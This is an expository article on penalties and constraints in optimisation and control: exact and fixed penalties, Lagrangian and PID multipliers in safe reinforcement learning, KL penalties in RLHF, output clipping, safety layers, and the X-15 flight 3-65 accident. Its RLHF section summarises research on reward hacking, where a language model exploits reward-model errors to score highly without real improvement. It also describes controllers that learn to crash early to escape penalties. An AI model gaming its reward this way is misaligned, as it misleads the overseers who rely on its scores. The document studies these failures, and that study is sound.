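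Such failures were rare in broader tests. On 260 small problems from a standard collection, the global version failed through greediness on two, both of which the local version solved. Birgin and colleagues also found little greediness when they ran the local version on 733 problems, which they attribute to how Algencan scales the problem and sets its initial coefficients. Greediness therefore seems uncommon on standard test problems with careful software. These tests don't show how common it would be with an arbitrary objective, since the effect depends on how the objective behaves where the designers never meant the search to go.

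As a remedy, they propose confining each search to a box around an earlier point and shrinking the box when the answer violates the constraints badly. In the ten-variable problem, the box shrank from 200 to about 3 in each direction, and the solver then found a feasible solution. Similarly, if x in the cubic example can never exceed 100, any coefficient above about 102 puts the global minimum back near x = 1. The penalty then works however strong the search is, but it relies on a hard limit that something else has to enforce.

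A steeper penalty can help too. With 60·max(0, x − 1)⁴, the cubic example has a global minimum, since a fourth power outgrows a cube. That minimum is at about x = 1.27, which violates the constraint by more than before. The same penalty would fail if the objective were −x⁸.

### Fixed weighted sums

People who train neural networks often simply multiply the constraint function g(x) by a fixed coefficient c and add it to the training loss f(x), minimising f(x) + c·g(x). Without a max(0, ·), the added term keeps falling as the search moves further inside the feasible set. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, that this method is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

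For convex problems, they show that a suitable coefficient exists whenever the solution has a Lagrange multiplier, because the multiplier itself can serve as the coefficient, though it may be the only value that works. In the first example, the weighted sum (x − 3)² + c(x − 1) is lowest at x = 3 − c/2, which equals 1 only if c is 4, whereas the exact penalty gives 1 for any coefficient of 4 or more.

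For nonconvex problems, there may be no suitable penalty coefficient. One example is minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest feasible x, which is arcsin ε. The weighted sum cos x + c·sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but has the worst possible objective value. If c = 1, the two endpoints tie. Even setting c to the true multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), does not make arcsin ε the minimum.

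An exact penalty does solve this problem. With ε = 0.5, the solution is π/6, or about 0.52. Under the penalty μ·max(0, sin x − 0.5), this point becomes a local minimum once μ exceeds the multiplier, 0.58, but the global minimum only once μ exceeds 1.73. Between those values, a local search starting at 0 stops at the solution, while a search that finds the global minimum goes to π/2 and violates the constraint. The coefficient a designer needs can therefore depend on whether the search is local or global, even in a bounded problem.

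Ramirez and colleagues also measured how much work it takes to find a coefficient. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, under the requirement that at most 50% of its weights be active. They looked for a suitable coefficient by bisection and counted a run as successful if it ended within one percentage point of the target. It took seven complete training runs:

| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
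|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The accepted run slightly exceeds the limit, although run 6 had already met it. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so the experiment is better evidence that tuning takes effort than that overshooting hurts performance. The paper also cites earlier work in which a constrained method needed only one run to solve the same problem.

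The disadvantage of a fixed coefficient is clearer in a second experiment, in which a simple classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed coefficients tried came within a percentage point of that target, and the nearest gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. A Lagrangian method, which raises the coefficient while the constraint is violated and lowers it when there is room to spare, hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, at 84% accuracy. The authors acknowledge that a finer sweep might well have found a fixed coefficient that worked.

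Adjusting the coefficient can still fail. On the cosine problem, the plain Lagrangian method oscillates or gets stuck at one end of the interval. It reached arcsin ε only after the coefficient's updates were damped, and then it did so at every level tested. This damping is mathematically equivalent to using an augmented Lagrangian.

Their last objection is that a weighted sum weakens accountability, because lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. A constraint writes the required level into the problem, so anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number.

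The critique in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* is narrower than the title might suggest. Ramirez and colleagues exclude classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations, and call them principled ways to solve constrained problems. They accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint for a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve in deep learning, and that a network can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data, a problem that penalties share.

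## Penalties in controllers that learn

The theorems about penalties describe where a search ends up if it solves each penalised problem well enough. A neural controller learns in small steps, guided by gradients or by noisy averages over trial runs, and a penalty affects those signals throughout training. The penalty can therefore lead training to the wrong solution even when its minimum is in the right place.

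### When crashing early is cheaper

In many simulators a collision ends the run. Engineers may add a penalty for coming close to a wall, so that the agent turns away before hitting it. Fairbank and colleagues describe how this can backfire when the route runs alongside the wall, because the agent then receives the penalty at every time step and can end it by crashing.

Suppose the route takes 10 seconds and the penalty is 2 points a second, so an agent that completes it loses 20 points. An agent that steers into the wall after one second loses 2 points plus the crash penalty. If the crash penalty and the reward for arriving add up to less than 18 points, the agent scores higher by crashing.

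A large enough crash penalty makes crashing score worse than avoiding the wall, but the agent may still learn to crash, because gradient search only compares paths that differ slightly. If the current path already ends in the wall, the crash penalty is the same wherever the agent hits, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Steering slightly more towards the wall ends the run sooner and reduces the total proximity penalty. The search can therefore settle on the quickest crash, a local optimum.

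This is one reason Fairbank and colleagues let their agents pass through walls in training. They also give every simulated run a fixed length, so an agent keeps accumulating penalties while it is on the wrong side of a wall and can no longer lower its total by crashing to end the run early.

### Steep penalties and stalled learning

Their penalty for being a distance x past the wall is

C(x) = k · max(0, 1 + x/r)ᵖ,

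where r is the width of a strip in front of the wall in which the cost already starts to rise. In their driving test k is 1, r is 1.5 and the power p is 8. The cost is 1 at the edge of the road and 6,561 three units beyond it, where the slope is about 2,200 times as steep as at the edge.

A network with random initial weights often drives far off the road, and the gradient then comes almost entirely from time steps when the car is already far off course. Fairbank and colleagues compare this to trying to save a car from going over the side of a mountain road by correcting the steering after it has left the road.

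Huge gradients nearly stopped learning, rather than making it fast and erratic as one might expect. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a burst of huge gradients early on makes the later steps tiny. RPROP, which has no such divisor, also did much better once the gradients were under control, so the optimiser was only part of the problem.

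They tried two repairs. The training algorithm works backwards through each run, calculating how a small change in the state at each moment would affect the total reward. The first repair clips this calculated effect at every time step so that no stretch of the run can dominate. The second replaces the penalty C with K·tanh(C/K), which is close to C when C is small and levels off at K.

| Test problem | Neither repair | Clipping at each time step | Bounded penalty |
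|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car round a circular track | 0 of 10 runs succeeded | worked at every threshold from 0.01 to 100 | 10 of 10 runs succeeded |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | least reliable | most reliable | more reliable |
| Controlling currents in a grid converter, fourth-power penalty | average error about 75 | small error at low thresholds | average error about 1, after a change |

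The change in the last row gave the bounded penalty sloping sides. An untrained converter controller starts far from its target, where the levelled-off penalty has no slope to learn from. On a second, more winding track, clipping gave consistently good driving and the bounded penalty did less well.

Clipping only the final gradient for the network's weights did much worse than clipping earlier at all five thresholds on the circular track. By the time the final gradient is computed, the off-road time steps have already set its direction, and clipping changes only its length.

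Both repairs have drawbacks. The clipped quantity is not the true gradient, so the usual convergence guarantee for gradient ascent no longer applies. The bounded penalty keeps a true gradient, but of a different objective, in which the penalty for a violation never exceeds K. In the driving test K is 20 a second, and the car can gain at most about 1.4 a second by making progress, so the penalty is large enough to deter violations. It would not deter a shortcut that gained more than K. Fairbank and colleagues capped the progress reward because a car could otherwise cross the middle of the ring and almost instantly get credit for a large part of a lap.

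### Constrained Markov decision processes

Choosing a fixed penalty coefficient is hard in reinforcement learning too. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe region. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred very large penalties. Raising the coefficient to 5 kept penalties low, but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

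The alternative is to state a limit and let the training adjust the coefficient. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a limit d. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward J(π) subject to

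J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

If the states and actions are few and the probabilities known, linear programming finds the best policy. A neural network that controls a robot needs an approximate method, and the most common is the Lagrangian method. It combines the reward and the constraint in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ],

and adjusts both π and the multiplier λ. In each round the learner runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages the cost. It then adds α(J_C − d) to λ, without letting λ fall below zero, and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. The number α is a small step size. So λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

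### Why the multiplier lags

A toy model shows the weakness of this rule. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the correct value of the multiplier λ is 1. Each round, the policy's average cost changes by 10(1 − λ), so the policy becomes more reckless when λ is below 1 and more cautious when it is above 1. The multiplier rises by 0.02 for every point the cost is above the limit and falls by 0.02 for every point it is below. Training starts with a cost of 25 and a multiplier of 0.

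| Round | Plain multiplier | Average cost | Multiplier with a proportional term | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 43 | 0.70 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 47 | 1.29 | 34 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 25 | 1.20 | 26 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 3 | 1.01 | 24 |
| 14 | 0 | 26 | 0.98 | 25 |

The plain multiplier reaches its correct value in round 4, but the cost is then 47, well above the limit of 25, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the cost is back at the limit, the multiplier is twice its correct value, and the policy becomes far too cautious. The multiplier then falls to zero and the cycle starts again. Over the 14 rounds the cost averages exactly 25, although it is above the limit in half of them.

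*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the lag in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which makes it a pure integral controller. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the violation is changing. The right-hand columns of the table add a proportional term of 0.05 per point but no derivative term. This stops the cycle in this model, but in real training the strengths of the three terms need careful tuning and often don't transfer from one task to another.

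Zhang and colleagues' own method uses ideas from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything unpredictable about the training, including noise and the effects of the changing policy, as one disturbance, which it estimates from the recent costs and cancels. The target starts at the policy's current cost and moves gradually down to d. This avoids a violent correction at the start but allows some early violations by design. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method lags less than the plain multiplier in a simplified model of training where the disturbance has bounded size and rate of change. The proof does not cover the neural network itself.

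They measured the share of training episodes that went over the cost limit, with five random seeds per task. These are the results with PPO as the underlying learning algorithm:

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | Disturbance-rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| RacecarButton | 97.4% | 97.4% | 81.2% |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
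| AntCircle | 14.0% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

In CarButton, a wheeled robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. Results there varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17 to 19 percentage points for each method. The learning algorithm also had a large effect. With two other algorithms, DDPG and TD3, about 99% or more of CarButton episodes broke the limit whichever multiplier was used. On most tasks with the four-legged Ant robot, violations were rare under every method.

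The disturbance-rejecting multiplier is an improvement, but on the harder tasks it still does not keep training within the limit. On CarButton, its average cost was 34. The reported figures imply a limit of 25, because in the runs where nearly every episode broke the limit, the average cost was 25 more than the average excess. Policies can also break the limit after training. On a simulated swimmer, policies trained with PPO and the disturbance-rejecting multiplier exceeded it in 14% of episodes, compared with 28% for PID.

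Even a perfect multiplier would only control an average over whole episodes. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want the constraint to hold in every state. They argue that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones, so they use a second neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state.

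Such a network makes the oscillation worse. Raising the penalty at one hazard also raises it in similar but safe states nearby, and the network can forget penalties for hazards that the policy has stopped visiting. They steady it by adding the quadratic term of an augmented Lagrangian, which reacts to a violation at once, and by training the network towards a calculated target for each state. They prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the policy in each round exactly minimises the current penalised problem. This is the solution condition again, which trial-and-error training may not meet.

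### Constrained policy optimisation

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues set out to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the previous policy is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

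If the learner solves this problem exactly, the new policy's true cost satisfies

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then going back to the old one. The bound covers the worst case and can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. To limit the overshoot to 1 when ε is 0.1, engineers would have to make δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning very slow.

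Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical. In practice, CPO is a further approximation that uses linear estimates of the reward and the cost and a quadratic estimate of the divergence, all calculated from a finite sample of runs. The learner then checks each proposed step against the same sample. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a successor, still describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, but that bound is a property of the idealised update.

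Achiam and colleagues said they expected the algorithm to take some bad steps, and they added a recovery rule that ignores the reward and only reduces the cost until the policy is back within the limit. They also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

In their simulations, CPO held the cost close to the limit, and in the simplest tasks almost exactly on it. The plain Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but went above and below it along the way. With the four-legged robot, this method looked acceptable until about the 350th round of training. Then the robot learned to run, which left the multiplier far too low, and the cost spiked. A long period of acceptable results during training is therefore weak evidence that a multiplier is high enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler agent within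 the limit, but that agent could earn much less reward.

### The penalty on drift in language models

Language-model training uses a penalty of another kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a base model π₀ and ask people to compare its answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train the language model to maximise

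E[ U(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

U(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and β is the penalty coefficient. If the base model gives a particular answer one time in 1,000 and the trained model gives it half the time, the divergence is about 2.8. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(U(y)/β) and rescales, so an answer that scores β points higher than another gains a factor of about 2.7 relative to it.

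This penalty keeps answers close to the base model's because the reward model learned from similar answers, so its scores for them are probably more reliable. The penalty does not encode a rule about behaviour. Some developers set a target for the divergence and adjust β to hold it there, which makes β an adaptive multiplier much like λ. CPO also uses KL to limit each update, but it measures drift from the previous policy rather than from a fixed reference. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), finds that standard KL penalties can underperform, but it concerns drift from the policy that generated the training data.

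The drift penalty is still in general use. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes modern pipelines as optimising a KL-regularised objective. The penalty measures how far the model has moved, but a small move can be enough to exploit an error in the reward.

### When the drift penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens. It expresses the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an answer and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with x⁻³, and light-tailed otherwise.

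Their theorem says that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are policies with an average score as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof moves a little probability onto answers with extreme scores. Suppose the policy gives answers that score above t a fraction 10/t of the time. That adds about 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. The divergence depends on how rare such answers were to begin with:

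| Score threshold t | Share of answers above it | Divergence if the tail is t⁻³ | Divergence if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score requires less divergence as the answers get more extreme. Raising β does not help, because the divergence can always be smaller still. With the light tail, the required divergence stays at about 10.

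If true usefulness is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the base model can hardly be more useful than that model. The heavy tail then comes from errors in the score, and the policy scores very high without any real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that the penalty works if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. In that case, the true usefulness of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

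Independence is a strong requirement, and they think real reward models violate it. Light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of usefulness are not enough. In their counterexample, V is normally distributed, and the reward model errs only on answers of middling quality, where V is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and as selection for the score gets stronger, average usefulness returns to zero, the base model's level.

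The failure theorem is about which policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow during training, which could still produce useful models. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed value. With the divergence fixed, a policy can raise its score by making its exploits more extreme while either using fewer of them or giving up some quality, and they argue that giving up quality is usually more efficient.

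They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the larger reward model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A search for adversarial sequences found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average score. But the search covered only a tiny part of the space, and a stronger optimiser might find more exploitable sequences.

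These results don't explain why earlier experiments by other researchers found that true quality falls when models optimise a learned reward too hard. That should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

One obvious fix is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. This has the same drawback as a bounded penalty for hitting a wall. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent receives the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

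Newer work changes the penalty instead. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes concentrating on answers that were very rare. It proves that the average score is bounded under any fixed limit on that divergence. The proof covers some tails heavier than exponential but not power laws such as t⁻³. It limits how far the score can inflate, but does not show that the answers improve. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes a sampling rule based on the worst case over a class of possible rewards, so its protection depends on the true reward being in that class.

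*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty by steering training towards regions where the reward changes gently, since the reward model tends to be accurate there. None of these results settles when it is safe to optimise a learned reward, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists that question among the field's most important open problems.

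### The case for penalties

Engineers have good practical reasons to keep using penalties. A penalty adds only one term to the objective, works with almost any learning algorithm, and doesn't need a model of the machine. Experiments also suggest that penalties are often good enough. Fairbank and colleagues trained pole-balancing controllers with soft barriers, and those that balanced for the full run did so without crossing the original hard limits. In the comparison by Achiam and colleagues, the plain Lagrangian method usually ended with a policy that met its constraint, and adaptive multipliers have improved since then. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not have the heavy tails that make a KL penalty fail.

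Defenders can also argue that a high violation rate in a simulator uses only computing time, since engineers can test the finished policy before using it. This argument applies only if the controller stops learning before it enters service and the engineers want an average limit.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from simulated robots, usually with a single constraint. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power stations and blending raw materials to a specification. These tasks have many interlocking constraints, and some mix on/off decisions with continuous ones. The algorithms it tested coped with some of the tasks, but others exposed what the paper calls fundamental limitations. When the learner tries to switch a generator off too soon, the power-station simulator penalises the violation and also corrects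 the command.

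## Clipping a controller's outputs

A simulator that corrects bad commands, as the power-station one does, doesn't have to rely on the learner to respect the limit. The simplest correction is clipping. If a motor accepts commands from a to b, clipping replaces the controller's command u with

clip(u) = min(b, max(a, u)).

A command inside the range passes through unchanged, and one outside it becomes the nearer end of the range.

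Projection onto a more complicated set picks the nearest permitted point in straight-line distance. If each motor has its own range, projection clips each command separately. If two motors share a power supply that limits u₁² + u₂² to 4, the permitted set is a disc of radius 2, and projection scales the commands (3, 4) down to (1.2, 1.6).

Projection works best on convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The nearest point is then unique, and a change in u never causes a larger change in the projected command. Neither holds for a set with a gap. Suppose a robot must not steer between −10° and 10° because an obstacle lies ahead. Projection turns a command of 0.1° into 10° and a command of −0.1° into −10°, so a little sensor noise can make the robot swing from side to side.

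Clipping gives the strongest kind of guarantee for the quantity it covers. The output lies in the range for every possible u, regardless of how engineers trained the learner, whether its training converged or whether it has since rewritten itself. The guarantee needs no model of the machine, but the learner must be unable to edit the limits or send commands by another route. The code must also handle every input. A division by zero can produce a "not a number" value, which some clipping functions pass on unchanged.

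### Permitted commands that still cause a crash

Clipping limits the cart's acceleration, but the engineers care about its position. Suppose commands are clipped to between −1 and 1 m/s², the most the motor can brake or accelerate, and the cart is moving at 3 m/s toward a wall 2 m away. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 9/2 = 4.5 m, so every sequence of permitted commands ends in a collision. Even at full braking, the cart hits the wall at √(9 − 4), or about 2.2 m/s.

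Clipping can even cause the crash. Suppose engineers tuned a controller for a cart that brakes at 3 m/s². The cart can stop from 3 m/s in 1.5 m, so the controller starts braking 1.5 m from the wall. If somebody later clips the controller's commands at 1 m/s² to protect the motor, the cart hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

### Side effects on other variables

Clipping one variable can also spoil its relationship to the others. Suppose x and y are the speeds of two conveyor belts. The first should run at 3, the second should match it, and the cost is

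(x − 3)² + 10(y − x)².

Without constraints, the best choice is (3, 3), which has zero loss. The engineers then require x ≤ 1, and also y − x ≤ 1 so that the second belt doesn't tear the goods apart.

| Method | Speeds (x, y) | Cost | Is y − x ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip x only | (1, 3) | 44 | no |
| Project onto both constraints | (1, 2) | 14 | yes |
| Solve the constrained problem | (1, 1) | 4 | yes |

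The original choice met the second constraint, but the clipped one violates it. Projecting onto both constraints together fixes this, but the cost function's value is still more than three times that of the best feasible choice. Ordinary distance weights changes in x and y equally, whereas the cost function puts much more weight on keeping the belts matched. If we use the cost function to measure distance from (3, 3), the nearest feasible point is (1, 1), which is the best feasible choice. But a filter can only do this if it has the cost function, and a filter around a learned controller usually has only the proposed command.

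Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, found this problem in energy management, where a controller coordinates equipment such as boilers, heat pumps and batteries. Early in training, the learner's proposals are still far from sensible, so the nearest feasible command is often a poor one. They therefore switched to a simple rule-based controller whenever a proposal's distance from the feasible set passed a threshold. In simulation, this raised initial performance from 86.1% to 92.4% of that of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

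### Wind-up

Many controllers use a running total of past errors, called the integral term, to remove small persistent errors. Clipping the output can make this total grow far too large, a problem called integrator wind-up.

Suppose a car's throttle is fully open at a command of 1, and its cruise control raises the command by 0.1 every second for each metre per second that the car is too slow. On a steep hill, the car runs 2 m/s too slow for 20 seconds at full throttle. The command rises from 1 to 5, although the throttle can't open any further. If the car runs 2 m/s too fast after the hill, the command falls by only 0.2 every second, so the throttle stays fully open for another 20 seconds.

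The usual remedy, anti-windup, feeds the difference between the commanded and the delivered throttle back into the integral term, which keeps the command close to 1 on the hill. The throttle then starts to close as soon as the car is too fast. According to the University of Illinois lecture slides *Integrator Anti-windup*, this prevents the overshoot but not the slower response, which is caused by the actuator's physical limit. The Lagrange multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning is also an integral term, and it can wind up in the same way while the policy cannot get its cost below the limit.

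Clipping can cause an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own parameters as it runs, to misestimate a parameter as well as accumulate error. Suppose the controller estimates the strength of the cart's motor by comparing commands with results. It commands 5 newtons, the clip reduces this to 2, and the 1 kg cart accelerates at 2 m/s². If the estimate ignores the clip, the motor appears to deliver 40% of the commanded force, so the controller multiplies its commands by 2.5. When it later needs 0.8 newtons, it commands 2. The clip leaves this command unchanged, and the cart receives 2.5 times the force needed.

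### X-15 flight 3-65

An adaptive controller ran into such limits during a fatal 1967 accident involving the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. The third one built, X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96, which varied the gain, or how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. The gain needs to be high in thin air because the surfaces have little effect there, but the same gain would make the aircraft oscillate in dense air.

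NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised its gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability, measured the small resulting oscillation, and adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a set size. The system proved reliable over 65 flights, and it damped the aircraft's motion on re-entry better than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s.

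However, a large command could saturate the electronics by driving the signal to its limit. The saturated signal no longer carried the small oscillation that the system measured, so the gain rose past the stable level and the control surfaces began to swing at their maximum speed. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could leave the pilot with no control in roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. NASA also points out that the electronic limits did not really restrict the pilot's commands, because the pilot could make larger ones through the mechanical linkage.

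On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) still described it as the only aerospace accident in which crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Thompson and Welsh describe the system's part in the accident in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a paper from NASA's Flight Research Center. About a minute after launch, an electrical disturbance, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, began to lower the gain. Small rockets steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the control surfaces, and the system switched them on when the average gain reached 90% and off when it fell to 60%. The lowered gain therefore left the rockets off for most of the highest part of the flight, and no instrument showed Adams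 this. He later switched to manual control of the rockets, apparently misread a display, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. It then went into a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control at 230,000 feet and a speed near Mach 5.

During the spin the gain erred in the opposite direction, rising to its maximum because Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation masked the signals that normally reduce it. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, but the pitch loop then became unstable. The tail surfaces never exceeded their rate limit of 26 degrees per second, but they swung back and forth through 20 degrees at that rate, which left Adams without effective control in pitch or roll. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the aircraft started to break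 up 17 seconds after this oscillation began.

Thompson and Welsh conclude that the loss can't be blamed solely on the adaptive concept, since other design choices, such as using the same surfaces for pitch and roll, also contributed. They add that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such compromises. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the adaptive system induced the oscillation, and that the resulting structural loads destroyed the aircraft. But they list the system's design only as a contributing factor. The causal factors they identify are that management did not require environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the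 first clear signs of malfunction.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined how the interplay between the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes a simulation that represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and went into a spin, and the adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin.

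The simulation therefore shows that such a failure could cause a similar crash. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967, because the 80% loss is an assumption. In NASA's account, the disturbance affected the gains and, through them, the steering rockets, which are not among the model's four control inputs.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern replacement that accounts for saturation. It compares the aircraft's response with the desired response from a reference model. Because the designers know the limits of the control surfaces, the controller can calculate how much of the error e is due to saturation. It subtracts this part, e_Δ, and adapts only to the remainder, e − e_Δ. This avoids the cart controller's mistake of adapting to a clipped command as if the motor were weak. In simulation, the new controller recovered from the same failure.

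They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated failure is not enough evidence for that. Their design also accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces turn but not on how fast, and in the accident the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) covers both kinds of limit. In simulations of an F-16 fighter, its adaptive controller remained stable when the control inputs reached their limits and performed better than a non-adaptive one.

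### A safety layer that depends on the state

A fixed range can't prevent the cart from crashing, because the safe commands depend on the cart's speed and its distance from the wall. The safety filter has to calculate a new set of permitted commands at every step.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, did this with what they call a safety layer. The engineers choose a safety signal c, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. A small neural network looks at the current state and outputs a list of numbers g, one for each part of the action a, which estimate how strongly that part affects the signal. The prediction for the next step is

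c(next) ≈ c(now) + g·a,

where g·a is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the learner's proposed action μ would break the limit, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that does not. A short formula gives this action:

a = μ − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)).

Suppose the signal is 0.5, the limit is 1, g is (0.3, 0.4) and the learner proposes the action (1, 1). The predicted signal is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, which is 0.2 over the limit. Since g·g is 0.25, λ is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The corrected action is (0.76, 0.68), which gives a predicted signal of exactly 1.

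They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two in which a ball has to follow a moving target inside a bounded region and two in which a spaceship has to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, they trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions before reinforcement learning began. The layer started correcting actions slightly before the ball or spaceship reached the true boundary, for example 0.05 units from each wall in a corridor 1 unit wide.

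Agents with the safety layer never broke a constraint in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode, across all ten random seeds on every task. Dalal and colleagues also tried penalising agents near the boundary, using six widths for the penalised strip. At every width, a substantial share of episodes ended in violations. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

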